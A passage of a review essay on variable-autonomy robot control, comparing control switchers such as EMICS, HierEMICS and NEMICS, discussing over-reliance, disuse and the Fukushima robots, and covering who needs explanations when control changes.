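A later simulation study, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), avoided this case by design. In each run, laser noise disrupted the robot's navigation for 30 seconds, and the operator had to compare pairs of shapes for another 30 seconds. These interruptions came at random times but never overlapped. Keeping them apart made the runs comparable, but it also meant that at least one of the robot and the operator was always fit to drive. Participants also knew that both interruptions were coming,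 though not when. A real fault may come without warning and when the operator is busiest.

Aviation researchers use the term "clumsy automation" for systems that save work in quiet periods and add work in busy ones. A minor fault can set off dozens of alarms and leave the operator with a long list of corrections while she is trying to find out what happened.

One remedy is to give the driver earlier notice. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose a car that simulates its planned actions to find situations it cannot handle reliably. It could then ask the driver to take over before reaching one, or change its plan so that no handover is needed. If the driver did not respond, the car might keep control. They outline an experiment with distracted drivers that would compare a beep alone with a beep plus an early request,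 a later explanation, or both, but they report no results.

An absent operator simplifies the interface design but makes the robot's task harder. If the radio link has failed, no message will reach the operator, and switching to teleoperation leaves nobody driving. The software has to detect the lost link and either carry on or stop somewhere safe.

### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a robot when they leave it in charge of something it can't do competently. De Winter and colleagues call this "misuse". It often happens because the automation has performed well in the past. In one experiment they cite, when drivers had to take over, those whose automation had always worked left less time before a collision than those whose automation had worked only half the time. The first group may have assumed that the car would deal with the problem.

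In one of the first fatal crashes of a partly automated car, the car drove into the side of a truck. Investigators attributed the crash to over-reliance, and the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to put his hands on the wheel. Such alerts do not tell drivers what the car can and cannot detect, which they need to know to judge when to stop relying on it.

It is hard to say how often this happens. US carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology between July 2021 and May 2022. That total does not show how far those cars had driven, whether people driving by hand would have crashed less, or how many of the crashes followed a failed handover. The figure is also several years old, and the technology has changed since.

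The learning study by Chiou and colleagues offers very weak evidence that people over-rely on autonomy when operating robots remotely. By their fifth run, participants left the robot in autonomy 77 to 79 per cent of the time. One of the experimenters, who had long experience with the robot, used autonomy about 60 per cent of the time and finished seven to ten seconds sooner. Participants may have left the robot in autonomy where a skilled driver would have been faster. However, this compares them with only one person, and the difference in autonomy use was significant only under mixed initiative.

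All the collisions in that study happened in teleoperation, so relying on the autonomy did not cause them. The laser noise appeared on the operator's map as scattered points, so she could see that the robot was having trouble navigating. Many faults in a real robot would not show on the screen.

### Disuse and the Fukushima robots

Disuse is the opposite mistake, in which the operator leaves the autonomy off where it would help. False alarms are a common cause, and designers cannot eliminate them. A warning threshold low enough to give people time to act will sometimes trigger the warning when nothing is wrong, and a higher one may leave them too little time. Some people respond to false alarms by switching the system off.

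Trust can be slow to return once it is lost. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Desai and others in which the reliability of a robot's autonomy changed during the task. Participants took longer to return to using the autonomy after it recovered than they had taken to abandon it. During that delay they did not know that the autonomy was working again, and people who have switched a function off have little chance to find this out.

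Fukushima is the standard example of disuse in robotics. Chiou and colleagues attribute the workers' distrust of autonomy to the conservatism of high-consequence industries, which is a different failure from operators trying the autonomy and disliking it. Records of the response suggest other reasons why operators drove the robots manually.

Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada were on the team that prepared Quince, one of the robots, and published their field report in the *Journal of Field Robotics*. After an urgent request from TEPCO, which ran the plant, the team fitted Quince with equipment for installing a water gauge in the flooded basements while TEPCO's prospective operators trained in a laboratory. The robot reached the plant on 20 June 2011, more than three months after the tsunami.

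According to Nuclear Engineering International, Quince had to trail a cable because it could not receive radio signals inside the reactor buildings. Its designers also had to allow for novice operators who might damage it where radiation ruled out maintenance. Before the accident, its developers had written software that adjusted its four flippers to the ground while a person steered.

Novices sending a robot where nobody could repair it might reasonably prefer the way of driving they had practised most. This would count as disuse if the autonomous functions would have helped, but it is unclear whether they would have. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* lists organisation, the operation scheme and "systemization" as the major lessons, which are matters for mission planners.

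None of this rules out distrust, but the remedy depends on who distrusted the robots. If managers decided that operators should drive the robots by hand, a better explanation on the operator's screen would not have changed that decision. Before the mission, the managers would have needed evidence of what the autonomous functions could do and how they failed.

People in emergency response are often sceptical of autonomous systems, according to *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), an account by robotics researchers of a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe with KHG, the emergency service that Germany's nuclear industry set up. The paper recommends variable autonomy as a way to introduce autonomous functions gradually while a person stays involved.

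### Trust, personality and practice

Some operators prefer one level of autonomy. Chiou's group ran an experiment to find out why and reported it in two papers, the learning study and the study of trust and locus of control. Ten people drove a simulated robot with human-initiative control and ten with mixed-initiative control. After 20 to 25 minutes of training, they had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. Each then did the same search five times in an arena 24 metres square.

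After every run, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Two statements were about their trust in the robot, two were about their trust in themselves, and two were about whether they and the robot had correctly perceived each other's intentions, which Chiou and colleagues call shared understanding.

| | Mixed initiative, run 1 | Mixed initiative, run 5 | Human initiative, run 1 | Human initiative, run 5 |
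|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Trust in oneself | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.15 | 4.7 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.25 | 4.7 |

The scores rose in both groups, though somewhat less with human initiative. The three increases were statistically significant only with mixed initiative, but the groups' averages over all five runs did not differ significantly. These results therefore don't show that only mixed initiative builds trust.

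Within the mixed-initiative group, people who reported better shared understanding made fewer switches themselves (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). This fits the idea that operators work better with a robot they understand, but a smooth run could also leave people feeling that they understood the robot. With ten people in each group and dozens of pairs of measures compared, a few correlations of this size would turn up by chance. The ratings also reflect only what people believed, so an operator with a confident but false idea of the robot would score well.

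Locus of control is a personality trait that describes how far people believe events in their lives depend on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck and other people (an external one). Participants were scored from 28 to 140 on a questionnaire, with higher scores meaning a more internal locus. With human initiative, people with higher scores tended to trust the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). With mixed initiative, there was no such correlation. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people who feel responsible for the outcome are reluctant to hand over a task, and that a robot that takes over by itself gives them a chance to see how reliable it is.

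Another of the study's results counts against that explanation. The score did not predict how much of the time people used autonomy, which averaged 80 per cent with human initiative and 77 per cent with mixed initiative. The less trusting operators evidently still saw plenty of the robot's driving. Nobody in the sample had an external locus of control, so the study cannot show how such people behave.

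An earlier study by Acharya and others looked at shared control. Operators with a strongly internal locus of control gave the most commands, and a high percentage of those commands conflicted with the robot's. Chiou and colleagues found no link between locus of control and the number of switches an operator made. People who like to be in charge may conflict less with the robot when they can take over completely, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

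Practice had clearer effects. In both groups, completion times fell from about 291 seconds in the first run to about 281 in the fifth. The experienced experimenter needed 272 or 273, so participants still had room to improve after about an hour and a quarter. Mixed and human initiative were equally fast. Given these results, Chiou and colleagues accept that learning explains part of the advantage mixed initiative had shown in their first simulation.

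Training also affects whether people use a robot's autonomy. In a search-and-rescue study by Marble and co-workers, participants spent 20 minutes getting to know a robot with several levels of autonomy and then practised on sample tasks. Some rejected the more autonomous levels, possibly because they had not learned enough about them. Marble's team thought 20 minutes was too short but realistic, since a rescue worker would train once and then use the robot infrequently.

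### Traded or shared control?

Several of these failures arise because the operator stops driving and later has to resume. One way to avoid this is to keep her driving throughout, with the automation helping. De Winter and colleagues debate this idea for cars, with Abbink arguing for shared control, De Winter arguing for traded control, and Petermeijer trying to resolve the disagreement.

Abbink proposes haptic shared control, in which a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the course the automation would take. The driver can go along with the push or resist it. She keeps her hands on the wheel and feels how the automation would steer, so she is already steering if it fails. Abbink thinks carmakers should use this approach for as long as drivers are responsible for taking over when the automation fails.

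De Winter answers that shared control has only slight benefits and has its own pitfalls. In one simulator study on a narrow road, guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113.3 kilometres per hour instead of 105.7, which may cancel some of the safety gain. And if the driver tries to overtake while the automation is steering to stay in lane, they turn the wheel against each other.

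The arguments on each pitfall are as follows.

| Pitfall | Traded control | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | Driver stops watching and may miss a failure | Driver feels the automation steer, but the forces can be too weak to show whether it is on |
| Loss of skill | Driver rarely practises | Driver keeps steering, but physical guidance may hinder learning |
| Uneven workload | Long idle periods, then a sudden takeover | Steadier work, though existing systems add status lights and warnings |
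| Riskier driving | Drivers go faster with adaptive cruise control | Drivers go faster with steering guidance |
| Over-reliance | Driver turns to other activities | Hands stay on the wheel, but attention may wander |
| Disuse | Needless braking and sudden disengagements annoy drivers | Forces that oppose the driver annoy her |

De Winter's strongest numbers concern emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, automation steered round a pedestrian, either alone or by sharing control with the driver through forces on the wheel. De Winter supposes that the automation is right in 99 per cent of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. Using the study's results, he calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The 10 collisions happen when the automation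 steers into traffic and the driver cannot override it. Shared control leads to more collisions overall because it still needs the driver to steer correctly when the automation is right.

Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate. Automatic braking acts only at the last moment, when no driver could react in time, and nobody drives expecting it to save them. De Winter calls this a "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a claim by excluding counterexamples. Abbink seems right that last-second rescue differs from everyday driving. But his case then depends largely on how often everyday automation fails without warning, and an experiment in which the sensors fail just before a curve cannot show how often that happens.

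Few studies compare traded and shared control directly. In one test-track study, the same algorithm steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle under both. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off, while under shared control they corrected the car's course and felt the steering wheel push back. They preferred shared control, though Petermeijer expects that either experience could annoy people enough that they stop using the automation.

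His resolution depends on how complex the surroundings are. In simple surroundings, such as a motorway, the automation can predict when it will reach its limits and warn the driver well in advance, so traded control is safe. In moderately complex ones, it may fail without warning, so the driver should already be steering. In the most complex ones, such as a crowded city centre, the driver has to drive manually. This hypothesis still needs testing, and the boundaries will move as automation improves.

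Rescue robots do not fit this scheme neatly. Rubble is complex and the robot's limits there are hard to define, which favours shared control. But a slow robot has time to stop and wait for its operator, which favours traded control. Traded control also frees the operator to mark a floor plan or talk to her team, while shared control helps only while she is driving.

Abbink's argument also depends on a steering wheel that pushes back. Many robots instead average the operator's command with the planner's in software, and her joystick gives no force feedback. She can't feel what the automation is doing, so she relies on the screen to show her.

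## Can better switching rules prevent the conflicts?

EMICS, the switcher that Chiou's group tested in Birmingham, took control of the robot from operators who had stopped to read a hazard sign, because its only measures were speed and lost progress. An obvious fix is to give the switcher better information about what the operator is doing. If it could detect that she was reading, it would leave her in control, and there would be no takeover to explain.

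Researchers have since built several switchers based on this idea or a similar one. The ones they have tested against EMICS cause fewer conflicts, but most of the new designs depend on guesses about the operator that can be wrong.

### Watching the operator

Panagopoulos and colleagues present HierEMICS (the Hierarchical Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher), the direct successor to EMICS, in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. HierEMICS adds estimates of whether the operator is paying attention and where she wants to go.

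To monitor attention, a webcam films the operator and software works out her head pose, or which way her head is pointing. Facing the screen suggests that she is attending to the robot, and turning to a floor plan on the desk suggests that she isn't. A webcam is cheap, and the operator doesn't have to wear a sensor. But head pose can be misleading, because she can face the screen while listening to her team leader, or look down at the floor plan to decide the robot's next move.

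For the destination, HierEMICS uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each candidate and revises it as evidence arrives:

P(g | o) = P(o | g) P(g) / Σ P(o | g′) P(g′)

Here g is a candidate destination and o is a new observation, such as the robot turning. P(g) is the probability of g before the observation, and P(o | g) is how likely the observation would be if the operator were heading for g. The sum runs over all the candidates, so the revised probabilities add up to 1.

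For example, with made-up numbers, an operator driving a robot in an office may be heading for the centre of the room, with probability 0.8, or for a hazard sign on the wall, with probability 0.2. She turns the robot towards the wall, a movement four times as likely if her goal is the sign as it is if her goal is the centre. The probability that she is heading for the sign rises to 0.2 × 4 / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5. A second such movement raises it to 0.8, and a third to 0.94.

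This calculation only assigns probabilities to the destinations on its list. If the sign is missing from the list, the probabilities of the other places still add up to 1, so the software may calculate a high probability that she is heading for a cupboard next to the sign.

HierEMICS has seven rules, ranked by how critical they are. EMICS needed no ranking because its three rules covered separate cases. HierEMICS uses more inputs, so two of its rules can apply at once and require opposite actions, in which case the higher-ranked rule takes priority.

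At the hazard sign, the robot is standing still off its route, so the rule about lost progress would trigger a takeover. But the operator is facing the screen, and the sign is now her most likely destination. If a rule that protects an attentive operator ranks higher, she keeps control. When she turns away to mark the floor plan, her head pose changes, and a takeover that would have been intrusive a minute earlier becomes useful.

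The new inputs help in some situations more than in others:

| Situation | Lost progress | Head pose | Likeliest destination | Who should drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sign off the route | Large | Facing the screen | The sign | Operator |
| Marking a floor plan | Large | Turned away | Next search area | Robot |
| Stuck at a doorway narrowed by a box | Large | Facing the screen | Next search area | Unclear |

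Knowing more about the operator doesn't correct the other faulty assumption behind EMICS, that whoever receives control can fix the problem. At the doorway, the operator's attention and destination are both clear, but neither shows whether the robot would get through any better than she can.

### Thirteen people and half the conflicts

Panagopoulos and colleagues tested HierEMICS against EMICS with 13 participants in a simulated disaster-response and inspection scenario. Experimenters counted an average of 9.92 conflicts per run with EMICS and 4.77 with HierEMICS. The participants' own counts fell from 9.00 to 3.85. Total switches fell from 28.15 to 16.38, and collisions from 1.23 to 0.23. Completion time and workload did not differ significantly.

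If each conflict consists of one switch by the software and one by the operator to reverse it, then the 5.15 fewer conflicts account for about ten of the 11.8 fewer switches.

The result for collisions is less certain because collisions were rare. The averages correspond to 16 collisions with EMICS and three with HierEMICS across all 13 people, so one or two runs with many collisions could account for much of the difference. The paper gives the p-value as 0.23, which would not be significant. But the reported test statistic, Z = −2.266, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint.

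Panagopoulos and colleagues do not say whether the people counting conflicts knew which switcher was running. Somebody has to judge whether a quick return to teleoperation was an objection or a change of plan, and an experimenter who hopes the new system will do better may judge in its favour. Participants had less of a stake, but they could probably tell the switchers apart. The fall in total switches is harder to attribute to bias, because counting switches takes no judgement.

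### Predicting the terrain instead

Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, left the operator out of their model and predicted how the robot would cope with the ground ahead. Their switcher divides the planned route into stretches and chooses a level of autonomy for each one:

ℓ* = argmax H(F, ℓ)

F is the set of hazards in the stretch, such as uneven ground or noise in the laser readings, and ℓ is a level of autonomy. H is the expected "robot health", a single number that combines several signs of how well the robot is running. The researchers took the values of H from earlier simulations, where they recorded the robot's average health for each hazard at each level. The switcher picks the level with the highest value.

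This comes closer to solving the doorway problem, because the software compares how well each driver would do before it hands over control. It can also switch before progress is lost, whereas EMICS could switch only after the error had built up.

The researchers tested the predictive switcher on a simulated robot and had usable data from 14 people, who drove the robot through an arena with each of the two systems, EMICS and the predictive switcher. The participants also compared pairs of three-dimensional shapes whenever they had time. They said "conflict" aloud when they disagreed with a switch, and an experimenter separately counted each time they reversed the software's choice within two seconds. The experimenter's count fell from 6.43 per run with EMICS to 2.21 with the predictive switcher, and the participants' count fell from 3.86 to 1.71. Nine people said they would prefer the predictive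 switcher in a new environment, four had no preference and one preferred EMICS.

There were fewer conflicts with the predictive switcher, but participants took 10.4 seconds to answer a shape question instead of 7.9. Ramesh and colleagues think this was because participants had less time for other work: the predictive switcher left them driving for 45 per cent of the run, compared with 36 per cent under EMICS.

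Prediction was also easier than it would be in rubble, because the researchers drew the stretches according to where the hazards lay and hard-coded the health values for each one. A robot on a real search would have to recognise uneven ground from its own sensors before reaching it. EMICS had no such advance knowledge, so some of the advantage over EMICS may come from the map of hazards rather than the switching rule. The operators also only had to get from start to finish, so the experiment did not test how the switcher treats someone who deliberately stops to look at something.

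Neither experiment found that fewer conflicts saved time. Runs averaged 177.8 seconds with the predictive switcher and 170.9 with EMICS, not a significant difference. These results bear on Chiou and colleagues' suspicion that conflicts had slowed the mixed-initiative runs in the Birmingham experiment. Experiments with 13 and 14 people could easily have missed a saving of a few seconds, and extra manual driving may have cancelled out any time the predictive switcher saved. Still, safety and what operators will tolerate are now stronger reasons than speed for preventing conflicts.

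Both experiments also used EMICS as the baseline. Neither tested human initiative, in which only the operator can change the level, although it had the best average time in Birmingham and rules out this kind of conflict. One of Ramesh's participants found EMICS so useless that they would rather have switched by hand. A switcher that causes half as many conflicts as EMICS could still be worse than leaving all switching to the operator.

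### Negotiating a switch

When software cannot determine for certain what the operator is doing, it could consult her before acting. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) took up this idea, and Rothfuß's doctoral thesis, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (2022), describes the switcher in detail. The switcher, NEMICS, adds negotiation to EMICS. When the operator presses her button, she opens a negotiation or states her choice in one already under way, rather than changing the level of autonomy immediately.

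The software's side of the negotiation depends on utilities, numbers that express how much it values each option. It starts with a high target utility and lowers it as a deadline approaches. At any moment it will accept every option whose utility is at least as high as the current target. A concession rate determines whether the target drops early or late. Negotiation researchers often write such a target as

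u(t) = 1 − (t/T)^(1/ε)

where t is the time since the negotiation began, T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. Suppose the deadline is ten seconds and the software values autonomy at 1 and teleoperation at 0.5, while the operator wants to go on teleoperating. With ε at 1, the target falls steadily and reaches 0.5 after five seconds, when the software gives way. With ε at 2 it gives way after 2.5 seconds, and with ε at 0.5 it holds out for 7.1.

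Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) present a fuller version of the model in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*. This version also estimates how readily the other side concedes, and adapts accordingly. NEMICS uses only the basic version.

Negotiation can be added to any switcher that assigns a value to each autonomy level, but it doesn't correct the switcher's mistakes. When an operator pauses to read a sign, the system now starts a negotiation instead of taking over. This is better because she can object before the robot drives off, but she has to stop reading to do so.

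Rothfuß designed a simulated course of about 720 square metres to provoke disagreement in some places but not others. In one area, 15 seconds of sensor noise slowed the robot's autonomous navigation and gave the operator a reason to take over. In another, the operator spent 15 seconds adding three-digit numbers, which gave both sides a reason to prefer autonomy. The disagreements came in two further areas, where the operator had to leave the route and drive up to three red balls around a victim while the software kept measuring progress towards the destination. Each participant drove the course once with EMICS and once with NEMICS. Rothfuß hypothesised that negotiation would reduce frustration, completion time, collisions and conflicts.

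The number of conflicts is the weakest of these measures for judging whether negotiation helps. NEMICS is designed to replace a string of overrides with a single negotiation, so overrides would fall almost automatically. Time, collisions and frustration are stricter tests.

The comparison also changes both the switching rule and the display, which is switched off under EMICS. Under NEMICS, the display shows a picture of each level of autonomy, marks the software's choice in blue and the operator's in orange, and shows the remaining time as a shrinking bar. The agreed level then turns green. The operator can see that her choice differs from the software's and how long remains to settle the difference, but not the reason for the software's choice. If NEMICS works better than EMICS, the display might account for some of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require a third group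 with the display and the old switching rule.

Negotiating takes time, which is a drawback in an emergency. If the robot is about to drive down a stairwell, the operator needs control at once. Agreement can be immediate when the software's values don't conflict with the switch she requests, but the danger is greatest when the software assigns a high value to the wrong level of autonomy.

*Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) presents a procedure for handling disagreements between people and factory robots. According to Rothfuß's summary, the procedure seeks consent within set time limits. If the two sides don't reach it, control is assigned according to priorities the designers have fixed for the task. An earlier scheme by Mercier and colleagues also relies on fixed priorities, but it divides control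 into resources, such as the robot's wheels or its position, and reassigns those.

Fixed priorities end a dispute quickly and suit a factory, where designers can foresee most situations. In a search, designers would also have to foresee whether the operator or the robot will know better. Giving the operator priority is right when she is reading a sign, but not when she has fainted. Time limits are similarly hard to choose, because a short one expires before a busy operator has looked up, while a long one leaves the robot idle when she cannot answer.

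The operator at the sign also probably has nothing to negotiate. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026), a report on software agents and robots that work with people, distinguishes disagreements by their cause. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. The operator's and the software's interests don't conflict here. The software has the wrong destination, and asking her where she is going would fix that sooner than negotiating over who drives. It can't ask very often, though, because repeated requests become a burden (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026).

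### Counting on the operator to step in

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats switching as a problem of minimising cost. Its method, Flip-Team, assumes that the person and the robot share a single cost, which covers how well the task is going and the effort each transfer of control requires of them. At every time step, it computes which of them should be in control.

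In the model, the person has more authority than the robot. When she is driving, control passes to the robot only if both agree. When the robot is driving, she can take over without its agreement, but does so only with probability p, her override propensity. A tired, busy or trusting operator would have a low p, and the model does not distinguish between these reasons.

While the robot is driving, let D be the future cost that the team would save if she drove instead. Let h be the cost to her of taking over and a the cost on the robot's side of a transfer. Compared with leaving the robot in charge, the options cost:

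- h − pD if she is to override without the robot's agreement
- h + a − D if both agree on a handoff

A negative number means that the option is better than leaving the robot in charge. Relying on her to override is worthwhile if D is greater than h/p, and it beats an agreed handoff if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

p ≥ h/(h + a)

This is the critical threshold. Banik and Hovakimyan set h at 0.3 and a at 0.2 in their test, which makes the threshold 0.6. If the operator's propensity is 0.7, an override is the best option when D is between 0.43 and 0.67. Above 0.67, the robot should ask for a handoff because the 30 per cent chance that she fails to act is too great a risk. If her propensity is 0.4, the team should never rely on an override.

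Below the threshold, the published switching conditions appear to contain a mistake. With p at 0.4, they prescribe a handoff when D exceeds a/(1 − p), or 0.33. But the team loses h + a, or 0.5, in a handoff, so when D is between 0.33 and 0.5 it would lose more than it saves.

The costs h and a are also chosen partly to keep the equations solvable. Both grow with the square of the robot's deviation from its target, so the operator's cost of taking over is almost zero when the robot is near its target, however absorbed she is in something else.

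In practice nobody would know p, so Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate it from what the operator does:

p̂_k = λp̂_{k−1} + (1 − λ)y_k

Here p̂_k is the estimate at step k, y_k is 1 if she overrides at that step and 0 if she doesn't, and λ sets how slowly the estimate changes. EMICS smooths its error in the same way. With λ at 0.9, an estimate of 0.7 drops to 0.63 after one step without an override and to 0.57 after two, below the threshold of 0.6. The software should then stop relying on her to step in, and perhaps alert her.

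But she may have left the robot alone because it was driving well. The estimate falls whether she is satisfied or has walked away from the screen, and an alert would be a nuisance if she is satisfied. The paper's alternative is to record, over many runs of the same task, how often she overrides the robot at each point. That could suit an inspection robot on a fixed round better than a rescue robot, which rarely makes the same search twice.

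No people took part in the evaluation. A simulated drone had to descend to a target altitude within three seconds, and a second control program, which corrected errors faster at a higher cost, stood in for the human. Banik and Hovakimyan set this program's override propensity by hand to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. They gave Flip-Team these values, so the test did not use the online estimate.

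| Strategy | Average total cost | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| "Human" throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Autonomy throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Switch when the error passes a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Over 1,000 simulated runs, Flip-Team therefore cost 6 per cent less than constant human control and 11 per cent less than constant autonomy. The savings of 35 and 47 per cent given in the paper's conclusion contradict its results.

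The simple threshold's poor result is interesting because EMICS works on a similar principle. The timing of the threshold's switches is a more likely cause than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, since it switched only half as often as Flip-Team. It transfers control when the error is large, which is when this model penalizes a transfer heavily. Whether real operators would show the same pattern depends on how well p and h describe them, which the experiment cannot show.

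Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, also propose a decision-theoretic approach that accounts for when and how the operator intervenes, and how engaged the operator is at the time. Any such method needs a way to estimate that engagement.

### When the guess is wrong

EMICS made crude mistakes that an operator could learn to recognise, because it took over if she stopped for long enough. HierEMICS might take over when she doesn't want it to because the webcam has misread her head pose or because the software has the wrong destination for her. Both errors look the same to her, since the robot drives off either way, but she could address the first by moving the camera and the second by marking a new destination.

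The one participant who preferred EMICS to Ramesh's predictive switcher worried that the newer system might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect", whereas EMICS made silly mistakes that were easy to correct. Ramesh and colleagues concluded from this remark that transparency and explainability should be key concerns in designing mixed-initiative robots. This is one person's opinion, but a count of conflicts would not show whether a system's mistakes are harder to detect.

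Some wrong guesses prevent a switch that should happen. An operator may be bent over her floor plan, trusting the software to take over if the robot stalls, while a badly placed webcam registers her as facing the screen. The software then leaves her in control, and nobody drives the robot. No alarm sounds, because the level of autonomy has not changed, and no one records a conflict.

A switcher could act more cautiously when its estimate is weak. Mirsky and colleagues argue that agents need to recognise when their interpretation of a person is unreliable enough to call for clarification, verification or restraint. A switcher that gives the sign a probability of 0.5 could wait or ask. This safeguard fails if the sign is not on the switcher's list of destinations, because the software may then assign a probability near 1 to the wrong place. The operator knows where she is going and could quickly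 correct the error, but only if the screen shows which destination the software has inferred.

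## Who needs an explanation, and how does the mission change what they need?

Showing the inferred destination on the screen helps the operator, but a rescuer next to the robot can't see the screen. Neither can the commander waiting for news of the search or the investigator who arrives a month later. A change of control matters to all of them, but they need to know different things about it.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft transparency standard that starts from such differences. (IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, publishes technical standards.) The draft sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It treats developers and maintainers as people who apply the standard rather than people who need information.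 But after a bad takeover, developers and maintainers also need information, as do the operator's teammates and commander.

### What each person asks

| Person | Question about a change of control | Why they ask | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why did it switch, and should I override it? | To act safely | Within seconds |
| Teammate on site | Will it move while I am next to it? | To stay out of its way | Before it moves |
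| Commander | Can it still finish, and does it need the operator's full attention? | To assign people and time | Before the mission and at each report |
| Bystander or person in care | Is it acting by itself, or is somebody controlling it and watching me? | Safety, trust and privacy | Whenever it is near |
| Developer or maintainer | Which measurement triggered the switch, and was it right? | To repair it | After the mission |
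| Safety certifier | When can control change, and is each change safe? | To approve it | Before use |
| Accident investigator | Who was in command, and could that person have prevented this? | To find causes and responsibility | Afterwards |

Designers can easily overlook the teammate. Suppose the operator stops the robot so that a rescuer can work beside it. EMICS, the switcher from the Birmingham experiment, would eventually take control and drive the robot away. The alarm would sound at the operator's desk, perhaps in another building. The rescuer needs a light or sound on the robot before it moves. The explanation can wait until the rescuer is out of the way.

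The commander may never touch the controls, but decides whether the software is allowed to take over and whether the operator can be given a second task. For those decisions, the commander needs to know the consequences of a switch in control more than the reason for it, for example that the robot is driving itself, should reach the next room in three minutes and will need the operator at the stairs.

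For people in care, Winfield and colleagues suggest a robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" If the robot's autonomy varies, the answer may depend on who is in control at the time. A remote carer might bring the robot to the resident's side to see him and talk to him, whereas the robot on its own might only phone for help. An honest answer has to cover both cases. The resident may also care when a remote carer takes over, even if the robot moves the same way, because the carer is then looking into his bedroom through the robot's cameras.

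A developer needs measurements from many runs, because one unwanted takeover may be bad luck, but fifty at the same doorway suggest a fault in the rule. A certifier has to judge the rule before anyone uses it. Winfield and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether the system works as specified, from validation, which checks whether it is the right system for the job. EMICS was following its rules when it drove away from the hazard signs, so it could have passed verification. To validate it, a certifier would have had to question the rules themselves.

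*Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), proposes software that would relay explanations from the robots to all these people and fit each one to its purpose, such as justifying a decision or learning from it. The proposal is conceptual, and Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton accept that it would add one more system for people to trust. Winfield and colleagues report a related worry from the drafting of the standard, that an explanation can introduce errors because it is the system's own interpretation of events. An investigator would therefore want the raw log as well as the explanation.

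### Three missions compared

The same person can need different information on different missions.

| | Disaster or nuclear inspection | Assistive arm or care robot | One operator, several robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | High in a search, lower in an inspection | Usually low, but high after a fall | High when several robots need help at once |
| Lost communication | Likely, and leaves the operator blind | Cuts off a remote carer, but not the resident | May cut off some robots and not others |
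| Operator's expertise | Trained, but perhaps out of practice | Often none, and the user may be ill or confused | Trained, but with little attention for each robot |
| Cost of an error | A missed victim, or a robot nobody can retrieve | Injury, missed medication or lost independence | A robot left stuck while another gets help it could have waited for |
| Most useful information | What the robot will do without a link, and what it did | What it is about to do, and how to stop it | Which robot needs help first, and how long it can wait |

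In a disaster, the robot may need the most autonomy when it is least able to explain itself. In Reinmund and colleagues' example, a robot has to carry on alone when its radio link fails. The team has to agree beforehand what the robot will do, and the robot has to report afterwards. In four minutes without a link, a robot moving at the Birmingham robot's top speed of 0.4 metres per second could travel 96 metres. When the picture returns, the operator needs to know the robot's route before she can make sense of what the camera shows.

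The consequences of an error also affect who needs an explanation before the mission. If nobody can retrieve a stranded robot, the managers who approve the mission need that explanation most, as the Fukushima case suggested.

The user of an assistive arm is both the operator and the person most at risk. If the arm's software infers that she wants the hot drink when she is reaching for the spoon, she needs to know this before the arm comes near her face. She also needs to be physically able to stop it.

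Care robots may change their level of autonomy over months as well as seconds. Reinmund and colleagues describe a robot that helps older adults with their medication. For some people it only gives reminders at set times, while for somebody with dementia it may have to move around the house and do more by itself. As a person's condition worsens, the robot may take on more. The person could miss a dose if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose some independence if it has too much. The resident, the family and the doctor need to know what the robot will now decide, with enough time to object, but a change this slow doesn't call for an alarm.

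A resident with dementia may not remember an explanation from the week before. Predictable behaviour from the robot and a simple signal before each movement probably help him more than reasons do, but his carers need a fuller explanation.

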